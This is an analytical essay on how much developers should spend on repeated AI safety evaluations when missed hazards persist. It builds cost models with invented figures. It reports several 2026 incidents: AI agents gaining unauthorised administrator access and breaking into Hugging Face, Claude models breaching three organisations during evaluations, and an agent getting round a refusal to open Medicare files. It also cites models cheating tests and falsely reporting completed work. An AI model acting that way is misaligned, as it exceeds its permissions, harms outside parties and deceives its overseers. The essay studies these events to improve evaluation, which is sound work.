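# How much to spend on repeated AI safety evaluations when missed hazards persist

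## Hazards that stay until someone finds them

An AI safety evaluation is a search for ways an AI system could cause harm. Evaluators set a model tasks, try to provoke it into misbehaving, read the records of its earlier runs and inspect the software around it. Engineers then fix what the evaluators find. Developers repeat evaluations partly because models and tools keep changing and partly because no search finds everything. The second reason matters for the budget because a flaw that evaluators overlook in March may still be there in June. Spending less in March can therefore leave the system less safe in both months.

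A hazard here means a flaw in an AI system or its surroundings that can cause harm until someone removes it, such as a hidden behaviour, an exploitable weakness, or a permission wider than the job requires. An evaluation round is one periodic search for hazards, and it includes removing any that the evaluators find.

A developer sets the staff hours and computing time for its own evaluation rounds. A regulator can demand rounds, or a government can run them through a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models. Outside evaluators have their own budgets but depend on the developer for access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testing before release relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, and some testers now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection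 with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. With access this limited, a larger budget would not let an evaluator search more.

Where money does help, it pays for computing time, people to design tests and read results, and test material, which can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, with serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy them on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

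### Stock, residual and what happens between rounds

Suppose a proofreader checks a technical manual before every new edition. She corrects some of the misprints, and readers live with the rest until the next edition. Meanwhile, the authors add new passages, which introduces more misprints, and cut old passages, which removes a few misprints that nobody had noticed.

The same bookkeeping works for AI hazards. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a stock (H) of 10 undetected hazards just before a round. The detection probability (q), the chance that the round reveals a given hazard, is 0.6. Evaluators can then expect to find and remove six, leaving a residual (S) of four. The harm rate (D) is the expected damage, in money, that each remaining hazard causes per period. Before the next round, one of the four disappears by itself, perhaps because the developer retires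 the model that carried it, so the lapse rate (δ) is 25 per cent. Five new hazards arrive (the inflow, n), so the next round starts with a stock of eight.

In symbols, S = (1 − q)H, and the next stock is (1 − δ)S + n. H and S are both expected numbers because we can't count undetected hazards.

Three of those eight hazards are leftovers from the first round. A cost-benefit test that counts only harm before the second round omits them, and how much this matters depends heavily on the lapse rate. If the lapse rate were 100 per cent, every round would face only new hazards, and an evaluator could budget for each round separately. So it matters a good deal which AI hazards persist.

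### Which hazards persist

Some failures are obvious without a search, and they can expose hazards that had gone unnoticed. OpenAI describes an example in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using tools) broke into the systems of a platform for sharing models and datasets. Late on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic from agents brought down a software-package service inside OpenAI's research environment. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and staff took the service offline. The outage led responders to discover that agents had held unauthorised administrator access to the service since 26 June.

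Other failures last only as long as the model is in use. If an odd phrasing gets one version of a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, the problem ends when the developer withdraws that version, unless its successor has the same weakness.

That proviso is often hard to meet for behaviours that training has put into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers make new models by training older ones further or by using their output as teaching material, and unwanted behaviour can carry over. Because of this possibility, on 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model chiefly responsible for the July incident, and of the models derived from it. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but another saved copy, with little traffic, was discovered on 29 July. According to the report, the agents active from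 8 July had also trained during a period when earlier agents had unintended access to one another and to the internet. This is consistent with the agents having learned the behaviour in training, but does not prove that they did.

Weaknesses in code and tools stay until someone patches them. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the package service on 5 and 6 July and closed the flaws they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were using a separate flaw in the same service, which the clean-up had missed because nobody knew about it. New hazards also appeared after the clean-up. Agents left material in storage, and on 19 July a different model, in another run, came across it and used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, security gaps also often result from human error, or from several unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks.

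An excessive permission is even harder to notice, because everything works as designed. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login to the package service. By 12 May at the latest, agents were using it to leave messages for one another, without exploiting a software flaw. Engineers removed the login from new workloads about eight weeks later.

The last class is faulty test environments, where the evaluation itself creates the danger. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the prompt told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and neither company knew. Claude mistook real organisations for part of the exercise and broke into three of them. Three different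 Claude models encountered the same kind of fault, so retiring any one of them would not have removed the hazard. This class is not limited to one developer. OpenAI reports, in a notice on third-party cyber evaluations, that its models went beyond the intended boundaries of tests at outside evaluators, including AISI.

All of these hazards are defects that someone could in principle find and remove. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a different kind of risk, called "accumulative", in which harm may build up through repeated use even though each single answer is acceptable.

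### Late discoveries in 2026

Three incidents from 2026 have dates precise enough to give some indication of how long such hazards go unnoticed. Two are the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases. In the third, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the fullest chronology, based on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

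| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Lag | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare portal files | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 days | Information Age |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July, with the intrusion itself on 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 11 days from first activity to alert, 6 from the last day of the intrusion | OpenAI |

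Anthropic's records had contained evidence since April, but the company did not begin to look until 23 July, two days after OpenAI made its own incident public. By the next day it had identified all three breaches, so the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the search. The breaches involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have revealed the problem sooner. The victims would not have raised the alarm, since the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing.

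In the Medicare case, the developer's lag was only part of the delay. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", then took another 29 days to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there found the email on 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI was responsible for one hazard, its agent's readiness to get around a refusal, and Services Australia was responsible for the other, the weak portal. OpenAI's discovery of the first hazard did not help fix the second until the email arrived. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that three other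 health-related government sites might have been affected, but did not confirm this. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

The Hugging Face lag looks short by comparison, but its length depends on the starting date. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main part of the attack to 8 July and the activities leading up to it to May. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen an agent exchanging messages with others and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The outage and the alert of 5 July followed. The first containment measures came on 20 July, 55 days after 26 May. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have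 prompted an earlier response. People had seen symptoms of the hazard several times, but the accounting above gives no credit for that until someone recognises the hazard and removes it.

Even the final alert was somewhat accidental. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

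These dates come from the companies' own accounts and from government papers, and there is no strong reason to doubt them. They do not yield an average time to discovery, however, still less a detection probability. Hazards that nobody has found are missing from the table, and those may well be the ones with the longest lags. The lags also run from the incident, whereas the hazard behind it must have existed earlier, possibly much earlier. (How evaluators can estimate what they miss is a problem in its own right.)

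All three incidents took place in internal or pre-release runs, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. A developer who counts harm only from the day of release will therefore start too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, similarly argues in a remark quoted by Axios that outside testing should begin during training, because a capable misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, would already do damage during training or internal tests.

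### Safety debt, and errors that pass to the next system

In software engineering, technical debt is a shortcut that makes later work harder. Safety debt applies the idea to hazards, with the residual hazard as the principal and the harm it causes each period as the interest. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted 31 types of debt in AI systems into seven classes by root cause, including data, models, architecture, documentation and testing. They link these debts to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities. They write that many of the debts are latent and spread through tightly coupled AI pipelines, the chains of data, training and software in which each part feeds the next. A flaw in one component can therefore cause flaws in several others before anyone notices it.

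The review catalogues what the literature describes. It supports the claim that safety debts exist and can spread, but it does not measure how fast they grow or what they cost, so it gives no figure for the harm rate. The debt metaphor is also imperfect, because a borrower knows what he owes and can repay it when he likes, while a developer has to find a safety debt before fixing it.

A more worrying form of carry-over arises if AI systems help to evaluate their own successors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, all at AISI, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming (covertly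 pursuing an aim of its own). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps to assess the one after it.

Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents are not sabotaging anything, and worry instead about honest error. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. Such judgements have no clear standard of correctness, and people make systematic errors in them. Even when every result is sound, researchers can go wrong by treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share the same assumptions.

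Bowkis and colleagues grant that human research has these faults too, but they expect the agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model under test what the test is about. Errors by agents with the same weights and training data will tend to be correlated, and the volume of research may hide these correlations. Human reviewers may eventually be unable to assess some arguments at all.

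This would be worse than ordinary persistence, in which a missed misprint stays in the manual but does not make the next proofreader less careful. A missed error in a safety assessment could lower the detection probability of the next round, because the faulty system joins the team that carries it out.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own measurements of current models. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 per cent of samples. These rates are high, but Bowkis and colleagues note that people can still catch such errors fairly easily. They have no measurements for the rest of their argument, which is that the errors will become harder to catch than human ones, that they will survive into a safety assessment, and that a developer will rely on that assessment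 to deploy a misaligned successor. In most sciences later work exposes earlier mistakes, and their case depends on the claim that alignment research lacks a safe way for this to happen. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against that claim, because misbehaviour in real systems did come to light, with limited harm, and developers changed their methods in response. The incidents cannot show whether the same would hold for a system that is much more capable and better at giving its evaluators the answers they hope for.

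## Setting the budget for one round

The simplest way to set an evaluation budget is to treat each round as a separate purchase. The developer pays for evaluation effort now so that fewer hazards remain to cause harm before the next round. Under the one-period rule, the developer keeps buying effort until the last dollar prevents one dollar of that harm.

To apply the rule, the developer has to know how the detection probability rises with effort. Suppose each unit of effort has the same chance of revealing any hazard that is still hidden. Each unit then finds the same share of the remaining hazards, so later units find fewer. With x units of effort, the detection probability is q = 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how productive the search is. If a = 1, one unit finds about 63 per cent of the hazards and two units find about 86 per cent.

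Each unit costs c, the effort price, and each hazard that remains does D of harm before the next round. The developer wants to minimise the sum of the two bills:

cx + D·H·e^(−ax)

One more unit of effort adds c to the first term and takes about aDHe^(−ax) off the second. The sum is smallest where these are equal, which gives a residual of

S = He^(−ax) = c/(aD)

The first dollar spent would prevent aDH/c dollars of harm. If aDH is no greater than c, that is at most a dollar, and the right budget is zero. Otherwise, the right budget is x = (1/a) ln(aDH/c). With this budget, the number of hazards left over does not depend on the initial stock, so a system with twice as many hazards needs a bigger budget but ends up with the same number.

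### A running example

The values below are invented for illustration. The developer runs an evaluation round every quarter.

| Quantity | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | n | 10 new hazards a quarter |
| Harm rate | D | $40,000 per hazard per quarter |
| Effort price | c | $1 million per unit |
| Search productivity | a | 1 |
| Lapse rate | δ | 0.05 a quarter |

The threshold is c/(aD), or 25 hazards. In the first quarter the stock is 10, and a $1 million search would prevent only about $253,000 of harm, so the rule sets a budget of zero. The budget is still zero a quarter later, when the stock is 19.5. In the third round the stock reaches 28.5, and the rule sets a budget of $132,000, enough to bring the stock down to 25. From then on, each round starts with about 34 hazards and costs $300,000. The 25 hazards left after each round do $1 million of harm a quarter.

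This assumes that the developer counts every hazard in the system. A developer can easily count only those that came with the latest release, since a release is usually what prompts the evaluation. In this example there are always 10 of them, so the first dollar of searching appears to prevent 40 cents of harm, and the developer budgets nothing this quarter or in any later one. Meanwhile the stock of hazards passes 100 in the fourth year and levels off at 200, where the 5 per cent that lapse each quarter equal the 10 that arrive. Harm is then $8 million a quarter, and the first dollar of searching would prevent $8 of it. Applied to the full stock, the one-period rule would call for an immediate search costing about $2.1 million.

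### The Gordon–Loeb model and its 37 per cent ceiling

The best-known version of the rule comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. If the firm spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. The potential loss is L, which already allows for the chance that nobody attacks. Spending z lowers the probability of success to p(z), and the firm chooses z to maximise

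[v − p(z)]L − z

The firm should therefore spend until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. If the first dollar would prevent a dollar or less, the firm should spend nothing. Replacing vL with DH and making p(z) exponential gives the same problem as the one above.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two families of p(z), the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss that the firm would expect without it. The families are v/(1 + kz)^m, with m at least 1, and v^(1+kz), where k measures how productive the spending is. For a fixed v, the second family is an exponential decline, so the running example can show where the ceiling comes from. Let r stand for aDH/c, the harm that the first dollar prevents. The budget as a share of expected harm is then ln(r)/r, which is zero at r = 1, peaks at 1/e when r = e, and then falls. With 68 hazards, the expected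 harm is $2.7 million a quarter and the best budget is $1 million, or 37 per cent. At 34 hazards the share is 22 per cent, and at 200 it is 26 per cent.

The right budget is often well below the ceiling. Whether the ceiling holds depends on the shape of p(z). *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts that Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it holds whenever p(z) is log-convex, which means that each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

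In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson looked at threats that a finite sum b can remove altogether, with p(z) = v(1 − z/b)^m. When m is just above 2, the best budget can come close to half the expected loss. Willemson then altered the curve beyond the optimum to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, which refuted their conjecture that the best budget might never exceed 37 per cent of the expected loss. Without one technical condition on smoothness, the share can approach 100 per cent. Some AI hazards may resemble these threats. For instance, an excessive permission is gone once engineers have withdrawn it everywhere.

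Other assumptions limit how useful the ceiling is to an AI developer. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra security has no fixed cost, whereas evaluators often have to build a test environment before they can find anything. They also assume that the firm is indifferent to risk, and they exclude catastrophic losses, for which that assumption would be unrealistic. Finally, all decisions and outcomes in their model happen at once. The loss from a breach may include future lost sales, but the model doesn't account for a weakness that persists and causes another breach later.

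*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies the ceiling to AI agents. It advises organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm from an agent's actions on review, circuit breakers and other controls, and treats anything above that as over-insurance. This is too strict as a general cap, given Willemson's counterexamples. It also depends on an accurate estimate of harm. A developer in the running example who counted 10 hazards would cap the budget at $133,000 a quarter, less than half of the $300,000 that the one-period rule gives with the full count.

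### A threshold that depends on deployment

In Gordon and Loeb's model the danger is given and the firm decides only how much to spend against it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets a firm decide how widely to deploy AI as well. More capable AI raises productivity, but Choi studies firms that can get the benefit only by giving the AI broader access to data and systems, so that a breach does more damage. With deployment A, defence spending d, capability θ and a loss parameter λ, the expected loss is

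[A/(A + d)] × λAθ

The fraction is the probability of a breach through the exposure that AI adds, and the remaining terms give the damage. For a given level of deployment, the first unit of defence prevents λθ units of loss. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on AI-specific defence and relies on its ordinary security. If λθ is above 1, it spends A(√(λθ) − 1). For example, at λθ = 4 it buys one unit of defence for each unit of deployment, which halves the probability of such a breach.

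The threshold works as it does in the hazard model, with λθ in place of aDH/c. Above it, defence grows with a square root instead of a logarithm, because Choi assumes a different relation between spending and risk. For fixed deployment, this relation is Gordon and Loeb's v/(1 + kz)^m with m = 1, for which they found a lower ceiling of 25 per cent. Nobody has measured which curve fits the search for hazards in AI systems, so the percentages are less reliable than the threshold, which appears in both models.

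Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it. This happens when λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, because the extra security burden then outweighs the gain in productivity. Choi expects the effect to weaken or disappear when firms can limit access without losing the benefit of a more capable system. A developer setting an evaluation budget can also lower D by restricting what a system can reach, which may be cheaper than further searching.

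Choi also points out that breaches can hurt outsiders, whose losses a firm has no reason to count. Suppose each hazard in the running example costs society $100,000 a quarter, of which the developer bears $40,000. The threshold is then 25 hazards for the developer and 10 for a regulator, so the two could set different budgets even if they agreed on every fact about the system.

### Proportionality tests and harm thresholds

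EU law requires regulators to weigh an evaluation's burden against its benefit but gives them no formula. Since August 2025, the AI Act has obliged providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and the principle of proportionality limits how much a regulator may demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain how the principle might apply. Several of them work at the European AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

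An evaluation must be suitable, meaning it gives enough information about the risk in question. It must also be necessary, so a regulator can't require it if a less burdensome one would be equally effective. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its informational value. In the hazard model, necessity means the developer should buy effort where c/a is lowest, and the third requirement limits x.

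The balancing test is more permissive than the one-period rule because it applies to the evaluation as a whole. In the running example with a stock of 50 hazards, a $1 million round would pass the test because it would prevent $1.26 million of harm. But the one-period rule would limit spending to $693,000, since the remaining $307,000 would prevent only $264,000 of harm. Proportionality also depends on the provider's size and capacity, which the formula does not include.

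Mougan and colleagues also measure benefit as information, while the one-period rule counts only harm prevented. Information has no agreed monetary value, and they say that how to weigh it against burden is an open challenge. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source code. HonestCyberEval shows the model the segments that contain planted flaws, so it is reassuring if the model fails, but a success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes a lot of effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, so its results are statistically more reliable, and it appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval by default and one of the others if there were signs of higher risk. This saves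 money only if the cheap default test rarely makes a dangerous model look safe.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected-harm thresholds. For each route by which someone might misuse a model, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI and adjusts for how freely the developer releases the model. Multiplying the same three quantities can give D, the harm rate in the comparison. In an invented example, if a hazard attracts 20 attempts a quarter, 2 per cent succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage, D is $40,000 a quarter.

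Anterola and colleagues compare the result with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from the definitions of catastrophic risk in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. They calculate that the developer of a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access, which implies that public access would cause roughly $67 billion of additional harm a year. They describe all the parameter values as illustrative, and note that the laws refer to a single incident whereas their figure is an annual total. They found the evidence on biological risks too limited to set a number.

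A developer can use a threshold of this kind to judge when harm is too great to accept, but not to decide how much to spend on reducing it, because the threshold doesn't account for the cost of reduction. It would treat two models with the same expected harm alike even if one were ten times as expensive to make safe. The one-period rule would leave ten times as much residual harm in the more expensive model, which a regulator might well refuse to allow. A developer can therefore sensibly use both, with the threshold as a limit on harm and the rule as a guide to spending within that limit.

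### What evaluations cost now

Running an existing safety test can be cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents behave in everyday assistance tasks, ran seven models on about 1,000 tasks each, at an estimated cost of $50 to $500 per model and $1,500 in total. These estimates are rough, since the prices and usage listed for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most expensive model, give about $1,050 instead of $500.

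The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on the model being tested. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, running the cybersecurity test Cybench cost $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1.

Larger evaluations have mostly measured capability, but they indicate what long agent tests cost. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks. Agents' results vary between runs, so one run per task is weak evidence, and running each task eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000. More expensive configurations do not reliably perform better. On one set of web tasks, a $1,577 configuration got 40 per cent right and a $171 configuration got 42 per cent.

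These costs are mainly for computing and leave out salaries, repairs and bought-in test material. More fundamentally, they don't show how many hazards a run reveals. At the running example's harm rate of $40,000, a $500 run pays for itself within the quarter if one run in 80 leads to the removal of a hazard, while a $320,000 exercise has to lead to the removal of eight. Evaluators rarely publish the figures needed to tell whether real tests meet these thresholds.

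How they allocate the runs can matter as much as how many they buy. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared an even spread of trials with a policy that favours situations where failure is likely and its impact high. With 50 trials, the policy found 86 per cent of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, while the even spread found 25 per cent. The policy's advantage shrank as the budget grew. A better search raises *a*, which lowers the threshold. If *a* doubled to 2 in the running example, spending would start at 12.5 hazards instead of 25.

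### When one round is the right horizon

The one-period rule gives the right budget when today's search does not affect the next round's stock of hazards. This holds if hazards lapse before the next round, as with a trick phrasing that works on only one version of a model. It also holds if each round starts from a clean system, such as a test environment that engineers rebuild from a verified copy every time. The copy itself has to be clean, though. OpenAI's rebuilt package service still contained a flaw. The rule also applies to the last round before the developer permanently retires a system, provided that no successor inherits its hazards.

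In the running example, a lapse rate of 100 per cent would keep the stock at 10. The developer who counts only the latest release would then be right to spend nothing and accept $400,000 of harm a quarter. With a lapse rate of 5 per cent, an undetected hazard lasts 20 quarters on average, but the one-period rule includes the harm from only one of those quarters.

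## Setting the budget when missed hazards carry over

Under the carry-over rule, the developer increases evaluation spending until the last dollar saves one dollar in costs across the current and later quarters. These costs include the harm from hazards that stay undetected and the cost of searching for them again.

The equations for the residual and for the next stock, H′, are the same as before:

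S = He^(−ax)

H′ = (1 − δ)S + n

Each round costs cx + DS, for the search and for the harm that follows it. The discount factor β is the weight that the developer gives today to a cost falling one quarter later. Writing x′ and S′ for the next round, x″ and S″ for the one after, and so on, the developer minimises

(cx + DS) + β(cx′ + DS′) + β²(cx″ + DS″) + …

### Deriving the rule

Reducing hazards from H to S takes (1/a) ln(H/S) units of effort, so choosing the effort is the same as choosing the residual S. At c per unit, the search costs (c/a)(ln H − ln S).

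Suppose the developer removes one more hazard today and keeps every later residual as planned. Today's search then costs about c/(aS) more, and harm this quarter falls by D. The next round also starts with 1 − δ fewer hazards on average, so reaching the planned residual costs (1 − δ)c/(aH′) less, which is worth β times as much today. At the best residual the extra cost equals the extra savings:

c/(aS) = D + β(1 − δ)c/(aH′)

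Once the system has settled, every round starts with the same stock, so H′ = H. Multiplying both sides by S/D and rearranging gives

S = [c/(aD)] · [1 − β(1 − δ)S/H]

The first bracket is the one-period threshold. The second lowers the residual by an amount that depends on how much of today's leftover hazard will still matter after the next round. A share 1 − δ of the hazards left today survives until that round, which misses a share S/H of them, and β discounts the result to today's value. If all hazards lapse, the next round finds everything, or the developer gives the future no weight, the second bracket equals one and the two rules are identical.

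S appears on both sides, but replacing H with (1 − δ)S + n turns the equation into a quadratic with a single positive solution:

(1 − δ)S² + [n − (1 − β)(1 − δ)c/(aD)]S − nc/(aD) = 0

The current stock of hazards does not appear in this equation, because going from 12 hazards to 11 costs the same whether the round began with 20 or 200. As under the one-period rule, a larger stock makes the round more expensive but does not change the stopping point. The best policy is therefore to search down to the same residual in every round and spend nothing in a round that starts below it. This holds as long as the harm rate, the effort price and the other inputs stay the same, and new hazards arrive at least as fast as existing ones would lapse if the stock were at that residual.

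### The two rules in the running example

The table uses the invented values from the one-period example and a discount factor of 0.99 a quarter, which is a discount rate of about 4 per cent a year. It shows quarterly figures after the system has settled.

| | One-period rule | Carry-over rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the round | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| Share of hazards found | 26% | 44% |
| Residual | 25 | 11.9 |
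| Search cost | $0.30 million | $0.58 million |
| Harm | $1.00 million | $0.48 million |
| Total | $1.30 million | $1.06 million |

Compared with the one-period rule, the carry-over rule nearly doubles the search budget and more than halves the harm, so total cost falls by about 19 per cent. If no hazards lapsed, about 30 per cent would remain undetected after four rounds under the one-period rule, and 10 per cent under the carry-over rule.

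Under the one-period rule, spending stops when 25 hazards remain, because removing the next one would cost $40,000 and prevent $40,000 of harm before the next round. But removing it would also save about $28,000 of later searching, so each dollar spent would return about $1.70. Costs and benefits balance when 11.9 hazards remain, where the next removal costs $84,000, prevents $40,000 of harm and saves $44,000 of later searching.

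Under the carry-over rule, evaluation spending on a new system also starts earlier, with about $500,000 in the second round, while under the one-period rule it starts in the third. A developer who switches to the carry-over rule after the system has settled under the one-period rule must spend about $1.04 million in the first quarter. Even allowing for the immediate fall in harm, that quarter costs $0.22 million more than it would have without the switch, but the next quarter's saving of $0.24 million recovers the difference.

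The developer keeps much of this gain even if it is fairly impatient. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models how people who rely on AI lose the chance to learn. In that model, the best use of AI balances its present benefit against discounted future losses, and short-termism leads to excessive reliance. Moderate short-termism matters less in the hazard model, though giving later quarters no weight at all is a large error. Lowering β from 0.99 to 0.9 a quarter makes a loss due in a year count about a third less, but raises the best residual only from 11.9 to 12.7. This is because later rounds catch many of the missed hazards anyway, so most of the expected harm from a missed hazard comes soon.

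### What it is worth to catch one hazard

The saving from one catch can also be worked out by following the hazard that the developer would otherwise have missed. It does D of harm this quarter. With probability (1 − δ)(1 − q) it neither lapses nor comes to light in the next round, and it then does D of harm again, which counts for βD today. The same happens in every later round, so the expected harm is a geometric series with the sum

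D/[1 − β(1 − δ)(1 − q)]

Dividing this by D gives a multiplier on one period's harm. The best residual today is the one-period threshold divided by that multiplier. The table reuses the invented values, with different assumptions about what later rounds will find.

| Share of remaining hazards caught by each later round | Multiplier | Value of one catch today | Best residual today |
|---|---|---|---|
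| None | 16.8 | $672,000 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | $75,500 | 13.2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | $44,200 | 22.6 |

Software engineers have used the same reasoning. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) sets out a model that weights a fault's future cost by the probability that every technique applied misses it. Finding a fault early is therefore worth less if a later test would probably catch it.

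Reliable future rounds therefore weaken the case for spending today. For example, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether researchers still understand the work that AI systems produce, with closer scrutiny after any failure. If 25 per cent of contributions would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random in one quarter gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If that failure rate persists, eight audits a quarter give a 90 per cent chance in the first quarter and 99 per cent by the end of the second. The smaller budget is sensible if the expected harm from a 10 per cent risk of waiting another quarter is less than the cost of nine audits.

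Splitting effort across several rounds does not necessarily make it less productive. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models workers checking AI output, uses the same relation between effort and detection as the hazard model. Under that relation, two rounds with half a unit of effort each have the same chance of finding an error as one round with a full unit. In the hazard model, the reason to search now is the harm a hazard does while it remains undetected.

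However, the catch rate a developer assumes for future rounds has to match the rate it will really achieve, so it cannot justify a small budget every quarter by assuming large ones later. In the running example, a developer who always expects the next round to catch 90 per cent of hazards will stop searching each time when 22.6 remain, and its rounds will then catch only about 28 per cent. The assumed and actual rates agree at 44 per cent, where the multiplier is 2.1 and the residual is 11.9.

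Uncertainty about future budgets can greatly raise the multiplier. Suppose it is equally likely that later rounds will catch 90 per cent of the remaining hazards or that the company will end the programme, so that nobody looks again. The expected multiplier is the average of 1.1 and 16.8, or about 9, and the best residual today falls to about 3. Putting the average detection probability of 45 per cent into the formula would give a multiplier of only 2.1. That would be correct if each round's funding were decided by a separate coin toss, because a properly funded search would soon follow any miss, but it is far too low when a single decision sets the funding for all later rounds.

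Developers have not always made clear how often they will evaluate their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for tying the frequency of evaluation to a "safety buffer" without defining the buffer or saying what determines the frequency. The developer did commit to an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and to further assessments if a model gained meaningful new capabilities. But under such a commitment, it might be a long time before an unchanged system is searched again for hazards.

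Detection can also weaken while a programme continues. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that repeated testing will eventually repair a given weakness if repairs last and the detection probabilities, added up over all future rounds, have no finite limit. Small probabilities are enough if they do not shrink too fast. If the chance of detection starts at 40 per cent and halves every round, the probabilities add up to only 80 per cent, and a hazard that does not lapse has about a 39 per cent chance of never being found.

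The multiplier assumes that a hazard missed today is as easy to find next time as any other, which is doubtful if every round uses the same method. Some hazards may be in that method's blind spot, so evaluators cannot find them however often they repeat it. These hazards have a multiplier of 16.8 in the example, but this high multiplier is a reason to pay for a different method, not for more of the same searching.

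### Fast replacement of models

Developers replace AI models quickly, so few hazards may last long enough for carry-over to matter. The model represents faster replacement with a higher lapse rate. If 50 per cent of hazards lapse each quarter, the stock would level off at 20 hazards without any search. That is below the one-period threshold of 25, so the one-period rule sets a budget of zero, and harm is $0.80 million a quarter. The carry-over rule sets a budget of $0.17 million, which reduces the residual to 14.6 hazards and brings the total cost to $0.75 million. The saving is 6 per cent, down from 19 per cent. If more than about 63 per cent of hazards lapse each quarter, both rules set a budget of zero.

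| Lapse rate a quarter | Total cost, one-period rule | Total cost, carry-over rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.30 million | $1.06 million |
| 20% | $1.18 million | $0.97 million |
| 50% | $0.80 million | $0.75 million |

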